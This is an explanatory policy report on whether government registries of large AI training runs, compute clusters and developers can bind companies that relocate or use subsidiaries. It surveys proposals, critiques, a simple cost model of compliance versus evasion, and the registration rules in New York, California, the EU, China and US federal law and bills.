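# Can registries of large AI training runs and compute clusters bind companies that can relocate or use subsidiaries?

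## What is a registry with access conditions?

An AI registry is a government list on which companies must enter their most powerful AI models or the large computing projects that produce them. A company that fails to register risks a fine. If the registry has access conditions, the company also loses something it needs, such as advanced chips, rented computing, an operating licence or the right to sell in a market. Registered companies keep their access while they remain in good standing, meaning they have filed what the rules require, reported honestly and accepted any checks that apply.

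*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) defines registration as a formal requirement that a person, company, property or product be known to a government agency before it can take part legally in a jurisdiction. Early states registered land and surnames to collect taxes. Registers of lawyers, doctors and securities brokers later also let governments punish bad conduct by removing practitioners from the register, which ended their right to practise. US agencies now keep registers of medical devices, pesticides and securities offerings, among many other things.

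Unlike a doctor, who is one person and usually works in one country, an AI company may consist of dozens of legal entities, train its models in one country and sell them in another. Removal from a register might therefore hurt the company badly or hardly at all.

### Compute, training runs and clusters

Compute is the processing power used to train or run an AI model. Engineers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. In a training run, which usually lasts weeks or months, a developer builds a model from data. The run's size is the total number of FLOP it takes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model.

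The figure of 10^26 FLOP recurs in laws and proposals, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls it a standard threshold for additional scrutiny. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40 per cent of that rate, 30,000 of them would reach 10^26 in roughly three months.

A compute cluster is a set of chips linked so that they can work on one task. The chips normally sit in one data centre because sending data over long distances slows the work, but Sastry and colleagues apply the term to any compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are geographically scattered. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise sets the threshold for a large-scale cluster at the computing power of thousands of high-end AI chips, wherever they are. Covering dispersed hardware has become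 more important as training methods have changed. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), newer algorithms could let developers use such hardware for frontier-scale training, meaning training on the scale of the most advanced models of the day. The paper proposes requiring registration of clusters above a set processing speed or memory size, alongside any rules on models.

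Compute attracts regulators because it is practical to control. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons: large-scale use of compute is detectable, compute is measurable, a few firms dominate key steps in making the chips, and a supplier can physically withhold a chip from a customer. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to withhold because they are easy to copy. An access condition works only if someone can deny access, which is easier with chips than with anything else in AI development. The policies the paper explores, without endorsing any of them, include compulsory reports of training compute from developers and cloud providers (companies that rent out computing over the internet) and an international registry of AI chips.

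### Notification, registration, licensing and access

Writers on AI policy often use these words loosely, and official names add to the confusion.

The lightest duty is notification, which only requires a company to inform the government of a fact. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for example, developers had to notify the federal government of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They did not need permission and held no status that an official could withdraw. President Trump's administration repealed the order in January 2025.

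*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) discusses registration alongside disclosure, licensing and auditing as tools of AI regulation. It describes registration as giving the government information about the registrant, its activities or its assets, generally before the activity starts, and then keeping that information up to date. Guha and colleagues compare registration to a "check-the-box activity" that lets officials watch a limited set of activities and respond when something goes wrong.

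Licensing prohibits anyone from carrying on an activity until an authority has examined and approved them, usually against minimum standards. A scheme's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a registry or a licence. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides only after weighing the costs and benefits of each product's use, so the scheme is in substance a licence.

A registry with an access condition lies between registration and licensing. Under US arms export law, for example, manufacturers and exporters of defence articles must register with the State Department. Registration gives them no right to export, but they generally cannot obtain an export licence without it. The Pacific Islands register of fishing vessels similarly makes good standing a condition of fishing licences. For AI, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that only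 developers who submit to oversight should have authority to train potentially risky frontier systems. Some proposals apply a similar condition to states, offering them access to chips if they join.

In practice, a registry differs from a licence when officials do not act. If the office is understaffed, licence applicants have to wait, whereas registry applicants are all admitted and offenders stay on the list, because someone has to investigate and decide before a company loses its standing. But where companies cannot do without the access, the power to remove them from the list is nearly as strong as the power to refuse them a licence.

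### The proposals for a national registry

Most of this discussion began with a short proposal, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), which argued that governments knew only what developers had chosen to reveal about the leading models. It proposed that developers of any model somewhat more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, be required to describe its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. The company would keep the model, and the office would keep the description confidential. Developers that made inadequate or deceptive disclosures would face substantial penalties, at minimum removal from the register.

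The third part of the plan contained the access condition, which would make it unlawful for developers to deploy an unregistered model and for customers to use its services. A bank or software company that wanted to build on a new model would first ask for evidence of registration, much as an employer checks that a new employee may legally work. Hadfield and colleagues attached no safety standard to registration. They expected most of those who complied to be harmless, and thought the requirement would be useful partly because it would show who tried to avoid such a modest obligation.

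Hadfield then worked out the details with three co-authors. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, suggested that a developer should register a model if it meets any one of these tests:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or a fragment of one)
- at least 10^12 active parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model uses while running
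- at least 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the main threshold, for a model trained mainly on data about, or shown to lower the barriers to, dangerous fields such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

McKernon and colleagues chose the figures to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and expected governments to keep revising them. Developers would register a model before public release, not before training. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm earlier, for instance if someone steals it or developers lose control of it during testing, but they judge that overseeing development would require far more government infrastructure. Under such a registry, a company could therefore finish a training run of any size, and use the result internally, without filing anything.

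Each entry would list the model's size, training compute and data, a general description of the hardware and architecture, its security measures and the results of any tests the developer had run. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. Similar models could share one entry as a family, but the developer would make a full new submission when a version exceeded the family's previous maximum by, say, 20 per cent in size, compute or data.

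The entry would also give the company's legal name, registration number, legal structure, address and contact details. Ownership structure, parent company, subsidiaries and percentage of foreign ownership appear only on a second list, of information that a registry could request but that may be "less vital or practical to share". Leaving them out is reasonable if the registry is meant only to inform the government. But it is a serious gap if the registry relies on the threat of removal, because officials who know only the legal entity on the form cannot tell how large a business it belongs to.

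Enforcement would rely mainly on customers. Businesses would be fined if they used a qualifying model without verifying its registration on a public search page. Developers who failed to register would pay a percentage of annual turnover or a daily fine. McKernon and colleagues cite banks' checks on their customers and the rule that US pharmacies must confirm a prescriber's licence, and they argue that spreading the work across the market means the government would not need a large inspectorate. They expect the method to work best between businesses, since prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot would waste public money. The registry would be national because lower levels of government would probably lack the necessary power over companies.

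Hadfield's 2026 paper describes two consequences of the customers' duty. The duty reaches foreign developers, because a company abroad has to register before it can sell to customers in the country. It also gives the government what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". If one developer discloses a dangerous capability that others have not tested for, officials can suspend registrations, and customers must then stop using the models. For this to work quickly, software would need to check a model's registration status continually, perhaps each time a customer's program calls the model. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines should also have to check.

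Hadfield wrote that the US had no registration regime specific to AI. New York has since opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act*.

### Doubts about feasibility

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, the fullest critique, has eleven authors, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who also co-wrote the 2023 proposal. The two works agree that governments know too little but differ on whether a registry is a workable remedy.

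Guha and colleagues point out a weakness in thresholds based on size and training compute, which are loose measures of what a model can do. Better algorithms let smaller models match larger ones, and a developer can add capabilities after training by tuning the model further, prompting it cleverly or connecting it to other software. A fixed threshold would soon miss models that matter. Hadfield replies that the threshold is meant to mark where the government's knowledge stops, not where danger begins, and so should move as the frontier moves. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, avoid much of the difficulty by proposing that laws on frontier AI cover large developers rather than particular models. Regulators would then not need to decide which version of a model crossed the threshold, but they would have to decide what counts as one developer,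 which is harder when a company can divide itself.

The agency may also lack the capacity to verify what developers report. A registry is useful only if its entries are true, and checking them may take an audit that the agency has neither the staff nor the legal power to carry out. The volume of entries could add to the problem if the registry covered every model, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone held more than 120,000 when Guha and colleagues wrote. But at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, only a few companies can carry out a qualifying run, and each does so once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, so an office could read their filings closely.

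The agency could still fail to enforce the registry's rules. US law requires sponsors of clinical trials to report their results to a federal database, with penalties of thousands of dollars a day for delay. Guha and colleagues cite an examination of a sample of trials that found almost 55 per cent in violation, while officials avoided punishing anyone. The duty that the registry proposals place on customers partly addresses this problem, because a business can refuse to buy an unregistered model without waiting for an official to act. But customers can see only whether an entry exists. A developer with a false entry keeps its access until the agency finds out and removes the entry, and officials may be as reluctant to do that as they were to penalize trial sponsors.

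Guha and colleagues also expect evasion. When the US banned exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell just below the limit. A developer could similarly adjust a model to avoid triggering registration while keeping its abilities. Regulators want some of this behaviour, since a company that stays below a well-chosen threshold has avoided the risk. In discussing licences, Guha and colleagues warn that US demand may encourage companies overseas to supply unlicensed models, even if allied countries adopt similar rules. Hadfield's market condition addresses this problem for sales to businesses that obey the law, but it would not affect a developer whose customers are elsewhere.

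Guha and colleagues criticize registration but acknowledge some benefits. They cite evidence that registration requirements reduced misreporting by hedge funds, and they expect that AI developers might also improve their internal controls if they had to register. They prefer a system for reporting incidents, which they think needs less technical and institutional capacity. Yet they acknowledge that officials cannot use incident reports well unless they can tell which reports concern the same system, and that registration provides the names needed to do so. The case for a registry as a list that helps officials identify systems therefore holds up fairly well against their objections, but its power to compel unwilling companies depends on what those companies stand to lose.

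### A simple model of the company's choice

The simple arithmetic model below is meant only to help keep the parts of that problem separate. It assumes that a company compares the financial costs of three options over the same period and chooses the cheapest.

- Complying costs C. This covers paperwork and inspections, and also any profit the company gives up by obeying the rules.
- Defying the registry costs p × S, where p is the chance of detection and S is the loss from removal. The clinical trials example suggests reading p strictly, as the chance that officials both detect the breach and act on it.
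- Leaving costs M + q × V. M is the cost of moving. V is the value of everything that the registry's member countries control and the company wants, such as chips, cloud computing and customers. The share of V that members can still deny after the move is q.

The registry binds the company only if C is lower than both of the other costs.

In an invented example, compliance costs a company $50 million, the chance of detection is 0.2 and removal would cost the company $2 billion. The expected loss from defying the registry is 0.2 × $2 billion, or $400 million, so the company complies. If it instead runs the project through a shell company worth $100 million, and officials can remove only the shell, the expected loss falls to $20 million. The company then defies the registry, even though the rules, the inspectors and the cost of compliance haven't changed.

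Better detection would not easily fix this. In the original case, compliance is cheaper if the chance of detection is above 2.5 per cent, but with the shell company that chance must be above 50 per cent.

Using a subsidiary therefore lowers S, and relocating lowers q. The table adds two more invented figures, a moving cost of $30 million and a V of $2 billion.

| Case | Comply | Defy | Leave | Cheapest course |
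|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal affects the whole company; members can still deny half of V after a move | $50m | $400m | $1,030m | Comply |
| Removal affects only the shell | $50m | $20m | $1,030m | Defy |
| Removal affects the whole company; members can deny nothing after a move | $50m | $400m | $30m | Leave |
| As in the first case, but with much heavier duties | $500m | $400m | $1,030m | Defy |

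With these figures, members need to control only slightly more than 1 per cent of V to make leaving a net loss for a company. So a registry has to keep control of something the company cannot replace, but it does not have to follow the company everywhere. The large V in the example assumes that such a thing exists.

The last row concerns what the rules require. McKernon and colleagues deliberately keep C low by asking mainly for information developers already have. If a government used the same registry to delay training runs or forbid profitable products, C could rise by hundreds of millions of dollars, and a threat that was enough to make companies file paperwork would no longer be enough to make them comply.

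The model leaves out much, including fines, criminal liability, reputation and the possibility that a company moves and uses a shell at the same time. It also treats p and S as independent, which they may not be. More hospitals, banks and government departments are likely to depend on a larger company's models, and all of them would lose service if officials removed the company. A regulator might therefore hesitate, which would make p lowest where S is highest.

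## Which AI laws already require registration?

Among existing AI laws, New York's looks most like a registry with an access condition. From 1 January 2027, Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. California requires reports but has no register. The EU requires developers to notify it of their largest models, and China requires companies to file before they release a chatbot to the public. The US federal government had a reporting requirement from 2023 until January 2025, and Congress is now considering a bill that would create a federal register.

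### New York's disclosure statement

Section 1428 is part of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and its final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit of the state's Department of Financial Services, will run the register. The state opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported.

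The Act's text, published by the New York State Senate, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. It counts as a large frontier developer, and must register, if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it, whether directly or through intermediaries. A rich group therefore cannot avoid registration by having a small subsidiary do the training. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing does not have to register, however much it spends.

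Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A data centre that rents out chips for a training run does not have to file anything unless it also trains its own model.

The statement must give:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
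- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York
- its principal owners
- three contacts, the first of whom must answer questions from the state.

The ownership disclosure rules depend on whether the company's shares trade publicly. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more of the developer, or did in the past five years. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the statement must list only owners of 50 per cent or more.

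Both lists cover the developer and its owners. Section 1428 does not require the names of subsidiaries or sister companies, although their revenues count towards the $500 million. DIGIT could require these names without new legislation, since the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The section registers companies and does not require any information about their models, such as their number, their training compute or the location of the chips.

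A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. DIGIT will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. Customers don't have to check the list and can legally buy from a developer that isn't on it. New York relies on the state for enforcement, whereas the proposal by McKernon and colleagues relied mostly on customers.

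### What a developer loses by not filing

Section 1428 requires a developer to have a current statement and pay its share of DIGIT's costs. The state has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If ten developers split that sum equally, each would owe about $1 million, though the Act specifies only "pro rata" shares, not a formula.

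In New York, a developer's right to operate depends only on filing a statement and paying. A developer that ignored its own safety rules or concealed an accident would still have a current statement. The attorney general could seek a fine for either breach, but section 1428 has no procedure for suspending or removing a registrant.

DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without a statement, but only after notice and a hearing. The same rate applies while a developer leaves false information uncorrected. Over a year that comes to $365,000, about 0.07 per cent of the law's $500 million revenue threshold. DIGIT can also charge a developer an amount equal to any unpaid share of DIGIT's costs, so staying off the register doesn't save the developer the fee.

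Other parts of the Act carry heavier penalties. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties cover failure to publish or transmit a required document, false statements about catastrophic risk, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own safety framework. The disclosure statement is arguably a required document, in which case a developer's first year off the register could cost it $1,365,000, still under 0.3 per cent of the qualifying revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a report with each new model and disclose serious incidents, but the Act lists penalties only for large ones.

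It is unclear whether New York could make an unregistered developer stop. Section 1428 opens with a prohibition but lists only financial remedies. The attorney general might be able to use section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which allows the office to ask a court to halt persistent illegality in business, and the RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law. No one has tested this against an AI developer. The Paypers reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how officials would act against companies that fail to register.

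Most large developers will probably register anyway, because complying takes only a short form and a fee that the state can collect in any case. We will therefore learn little from their compliance about how they would respond to heavier duties.

The law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, wherever the developer has its headquarters. A company that moved its offices and computers abroad but kept its New York customers would still have to file unless it withdrew the model from the state. New York would find it harder, though, to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the US.

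### California's reports

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's lawmakers copied its thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million when they amended the RAISE Act. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a model, and must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York.

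California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to register, pay a fee or disclose who owns them. A developer can lawfully train and sell a model in the state without ever having filed anything there, as long as no report is due yet. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks the rules, but the law doesn't make compliance a condition of operating. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which adds independent audits and takes effect at the start of 2027.

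Of the two biggest state laws, California's requires developers to report risks and accidents but not who owns the developer. New York's will require both, in separate filings to the same office, DIGIT, which can compare what a company reports about its risks with what it reports about its ownership.

### The EU's notification duty

Of the laws in force, the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to report individual models, comes closest to registering training runs. It presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will. Developers allocate chips to a large training run well in advance, so they may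 have to notify the Commission before the run ends.

A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the compute threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model's capabilities or reach equivalent. This flexibility partly answers the objection by Guha and colleagues that compute is a loose measure of what a model can do, but it creates more work for officials. The Commission must also publish a list of the models classified as posing systemic risk.

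A provider that misses the notification deadline violates the EU AI Act, but the Act doesn't bar its model from the market for that alone. Article 54 comes closer to a condition of market access for companies based outside the EU. Before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, they must appoint an authorised representative established in the EU, who keeps the technical documents and deals with regulators. Free, open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk.

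The representative also gives the EU a modest form of good standing. A representative with reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must end the mandate and tell the Commission's AI Office why. The provider must then find another representative, who will presumably ask why the last one left. But the arrangement depends on someone the provider chose and pays, who may know little about what happens in a laboratory abroad.

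Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, and rises with turnover above that. Ignoring exchange rates, €15 million is about forty times what New York would charge a company for going unregistered for a year.

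The AI Omnibus, a recent package of amendments, kept the August date for general-purpose models but postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027. Those rules include a true registry, a public EU database in which providers must enter most such systems before selling them. The database covers uses of AI but does not record training runs or compute clusters.

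The Commission began using its investigatory powers on 29 August 2026, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some went to developers of the most advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. Nobody could fine companies during the first year of the publication requirement, which may explain some of the missing summaries. The office is also small for its task. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July.

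The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established, so a company could avoid it by staying out of that market but not by relocating. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, also exclude a model that a company uses only for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, under the recitals, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer therefore cannot rely on this exclusion to keep a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP for its own research without notifying the Commission.

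### China's filing before release

China's filing requirement for generative AI works much like a licence. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, as almost any popular chatbot could, the provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

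A company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which passes the application to national officials. The company submits its own safety assessment, along with material such as lists of blocked keywords and test questions. Under a technical standard from February 2024, at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were also testing models themselves, including those of ByteDance and Alibaba. Much of this testing concerns political content, so passing is weak evidence that a model avoids the catastrophic risks that the New York and California laws address.

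The regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the process, and had listed 302 by the end of 2024. An app built on a listed model can go through a simpler local registration. The app must show users its model's name and filing number, so customers and app stores can check that the model is listed.

China's generative AI filing builds on rules for recommendation algorithms that took effect in 2022. Under those rules, officials can revoke a filing obtained with false documents, and they cancel a filing if the authorities have shut the provider's website or withdrawn its business licence for serious violations. The 2023 measures also let officials suspend a service. A Chinese provider's access therefore depends partly on its conduct, unlike a New York registrant's.

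If a foreign provider serves the Chinese public without complying, the measures direct the regulator to have other agencies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking the service. China can do this even if the company has no office or bank account there. The measures exempt organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory in Beijing could train a model of any size for research, or for customers abroad, without filing under them.

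### The lapsed federal reporting duty

The US government briefly had rules that covered both training runs and compute clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to tell the Department of Commerce when they were planning or developing a model that would use more than 10^26 FLOP in training. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training plans, security measures and safety test results, and say who owned and held the finished model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned).

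Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had a separate duty to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models on it. The order set the interim threshold at a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second in a single data centre, with fast connections between the machines. That is about 100,000 H100s, so an operator with 60,000 at each of two sites would not have had to report either cluster.

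The order rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. In September 2024 the department proposed requiring quarterly reports from "covered U.S. persons", a term that included companies organized under US law and their foreign branches. A subsidiary incorporated abroad is a separate company under foreign law, so as the definition was worded, a US group could have avoided the requirement by assigning a training run to a foreign subsidiary.

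The department never finished the rule, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Any president can revoke an executive order, so companies deciding where to build data centres that will run for a decade or more have little reason to plan around a registry that rests on one.

### Could federal law override the states?

The main legal threat to New York's register is federal pre-emption, the power of Congress to displace state law. Congress has so far declined to use this power on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

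The White House then tried other means. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which a federal scheme would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. None of these measures is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department, so legal pressure may work without a judgment.

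The more serious candidate is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would create a separate federal register. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would register with a new under secretary in the Department of Commerce, who would keep a public list. A developer counts as large if it has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, counting affiliates. This definition would cover some companies that New York's revenue test misses. The transparency and reporting section, which contains the duty to register, carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, a thousand times New York's daily rate for failing to file.

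Under the same bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could challenge the order, and the government would bear the burden of justifying it. This power is stronger than any in the state laws, but the bill doesn't link it to the register. A company that didn't file would face fines, and the Secretary could suspend a model even if its developer had met every filing requirement.

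The July version would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and Trahan's summary named the RAISE Act and SB 53 among its targets. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline in which the federal rules would be a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. Lawyers could argue either way about whether New York's section 1428 is more protective than the July version, because New York forbids unregistered development and fines developers $1,000 a day for it, while the July version has no such prohibition but far larger fines.

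*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not yet signed on to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. A floor would therefore need some Republican support, and a sweeping ban on state laws looks unlikely to pass the next Congress. Section 1428 will probably take effect on schedule, though a federal register may later replace it or operate alongside it.

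| Law | Unit registered | Access condition | Sanction | Reach over foreign firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act, section 1428 (from 1 January 2027) | Large developer | Current statement and payment of fee; conduct is irrelevant | $1,000 a day plus unpaid fees; arguably also $1m, then $3m | Any large developer whose model is developed, deployed or operating in the state |
| California, SB 53 | None; developers publish documents and send reports | None | Up to $1m per violation | Headquarters do not decide coverage |
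| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Non-EU providers need a representative before sale; notification is not a condition | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m; restriction or withdrawal of the model | Any provider that places a model on the EU market |
| China, generative AI measures | Public-facing service and its algorithm | Security assessment and filing before public release | Suspension of service; revocation of filing | Blocking of non-compliant services from abroad |
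| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Training run; compute cluster | None | Defense Production Act penalties | Draft rule covered US companies and their foreign branches |
| US FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026 version) | Large developer | None tied to registration; separate emergency orders | Up to $1m per violation per day; $10m for defying an emergency order | Developers operating in US interstate or foreign commerce |

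## What should be registered, and how could the data be checked?

A registry could list chips, clusters, training runs, models or companies. New York will list companies and the EU lists models, while the revoked US executive order covered both runs and clusters.

| Unit | How visible it is | How easily it changes hands | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Easy to count at the factory, hard to trace after resale | Very easily; a trader can resell a server or ship it abroad | Who uses the chip, and for what |
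| Cluster | Large sites show up in satellite images and on the power grid | The building stays put, but tenants come and go | Who is renting the machines |
| Training run | Only the developer and its computing supplier can see it | A developer can pause a run and resume it elsewhere | Capability gained after training |
| Model | Often invisible until release | Anyone with access can copy the files | Stolen research, poor security, groups of small models working together |
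| Company | Appears in company registers and accounts | Owners can sell it, split it or add subsidiaries | Capable developers below the size threshold |

A chip register could start out nearly complete, because one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The register would become less accurate with every resale. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that a country can't take back an exported chip or control its use, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time. Officials could still deny new chips to a company that broke the rules, but the company would keep the chips it already had.

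Clusters are easier to track. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes that a data centre large enough for frontier training uses too much power and land to hide. A satellite image of the site doesn't show whose work the machines are doing, however. The paper's proposal to register clusters by processing power or memory is aimed at developers who spread their training over smaller sites.

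### The arithmetic of a training run

Officials can't see a training run from outside, but they can estimate its size from four numbers:

total FLOP = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Suppose a developer wants to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), using chips that peak at 10^15 FLOP per second and run at 40 per cent utilisation. Each chip contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the developer needs about 29,000 chips. Finishing in 50 days would take twice as many. The 100-day run would need about 39,000 chips at 30 per cent utilisation and about 23,000 at 50 per cent.

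The same run uses about 69 million chip-hours. Cloud providers charge by the chip-hour, so Egan and Heim argue that a provider can tell when a customer is approaching a threshold without looking at the customer's code or data.

A provider that doesn't know a customer's utilisation can assume 100 per cent to calculate the most computation the customer could do. On that assumption, a customer using 16-bit numbers would need at least 11,600 H100 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so officials should be cautious and rule out only customers with fewer than about 5,800 chips.

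A high compute total doesn't prove that a large training run took place, since the customer may have trained several smaller models or used the chips to run models for the public. A low total can also mislead, because if a developer trained for 17 days with each of six providers in turn, each provider would record only about a sixth of the threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends that providers record the rate of use as well as the total. A customer running 29,000 chips would stand out within a day.

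### What a compute threshold catches

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can be applied before a training run starts, when the developer knows roughly how much compute the run will need but nobody can yet test what the model can do. The threshold also exempts most of the industry. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and a company that can spend that much on one model can afford the administrative cost of registering it. Heim and colleagues add that new capabilities, and the risks they bring, are likely to appear first in models that need a lot of compute.

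But, as Guha and colleagues objected, developers can also add capabilities after training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performed better when it had more time to work on a question. That extra computation happens at inference, when the finished model is answering users, so it doesn't count toward the training total. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that training o1-mini almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP.

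Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that samples many answers or reasons at length. The figures are illustrative, but the difference would matter to a registry because, by the arithmetic above, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 290 chips for 100 days, and many ordinary customers rent that many. Neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American one counts compute used at inference.

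Distillation also weakens the compute threshold. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model will gain some of the large one's abilities for a fraction of the compute. If the same company made both, its large model should already be on the register. But another company could train the small model, perhaps by buying ordinary access to the large one, and its own training compute may stay far below the threshold.

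The total is also becoming harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the compute lost when a run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy. If models learn continuously while in use, training has no clear end. Two honest developers could therefore report different totals for the same work, and a dishonest one could choose a definition that kept it below the threshold.

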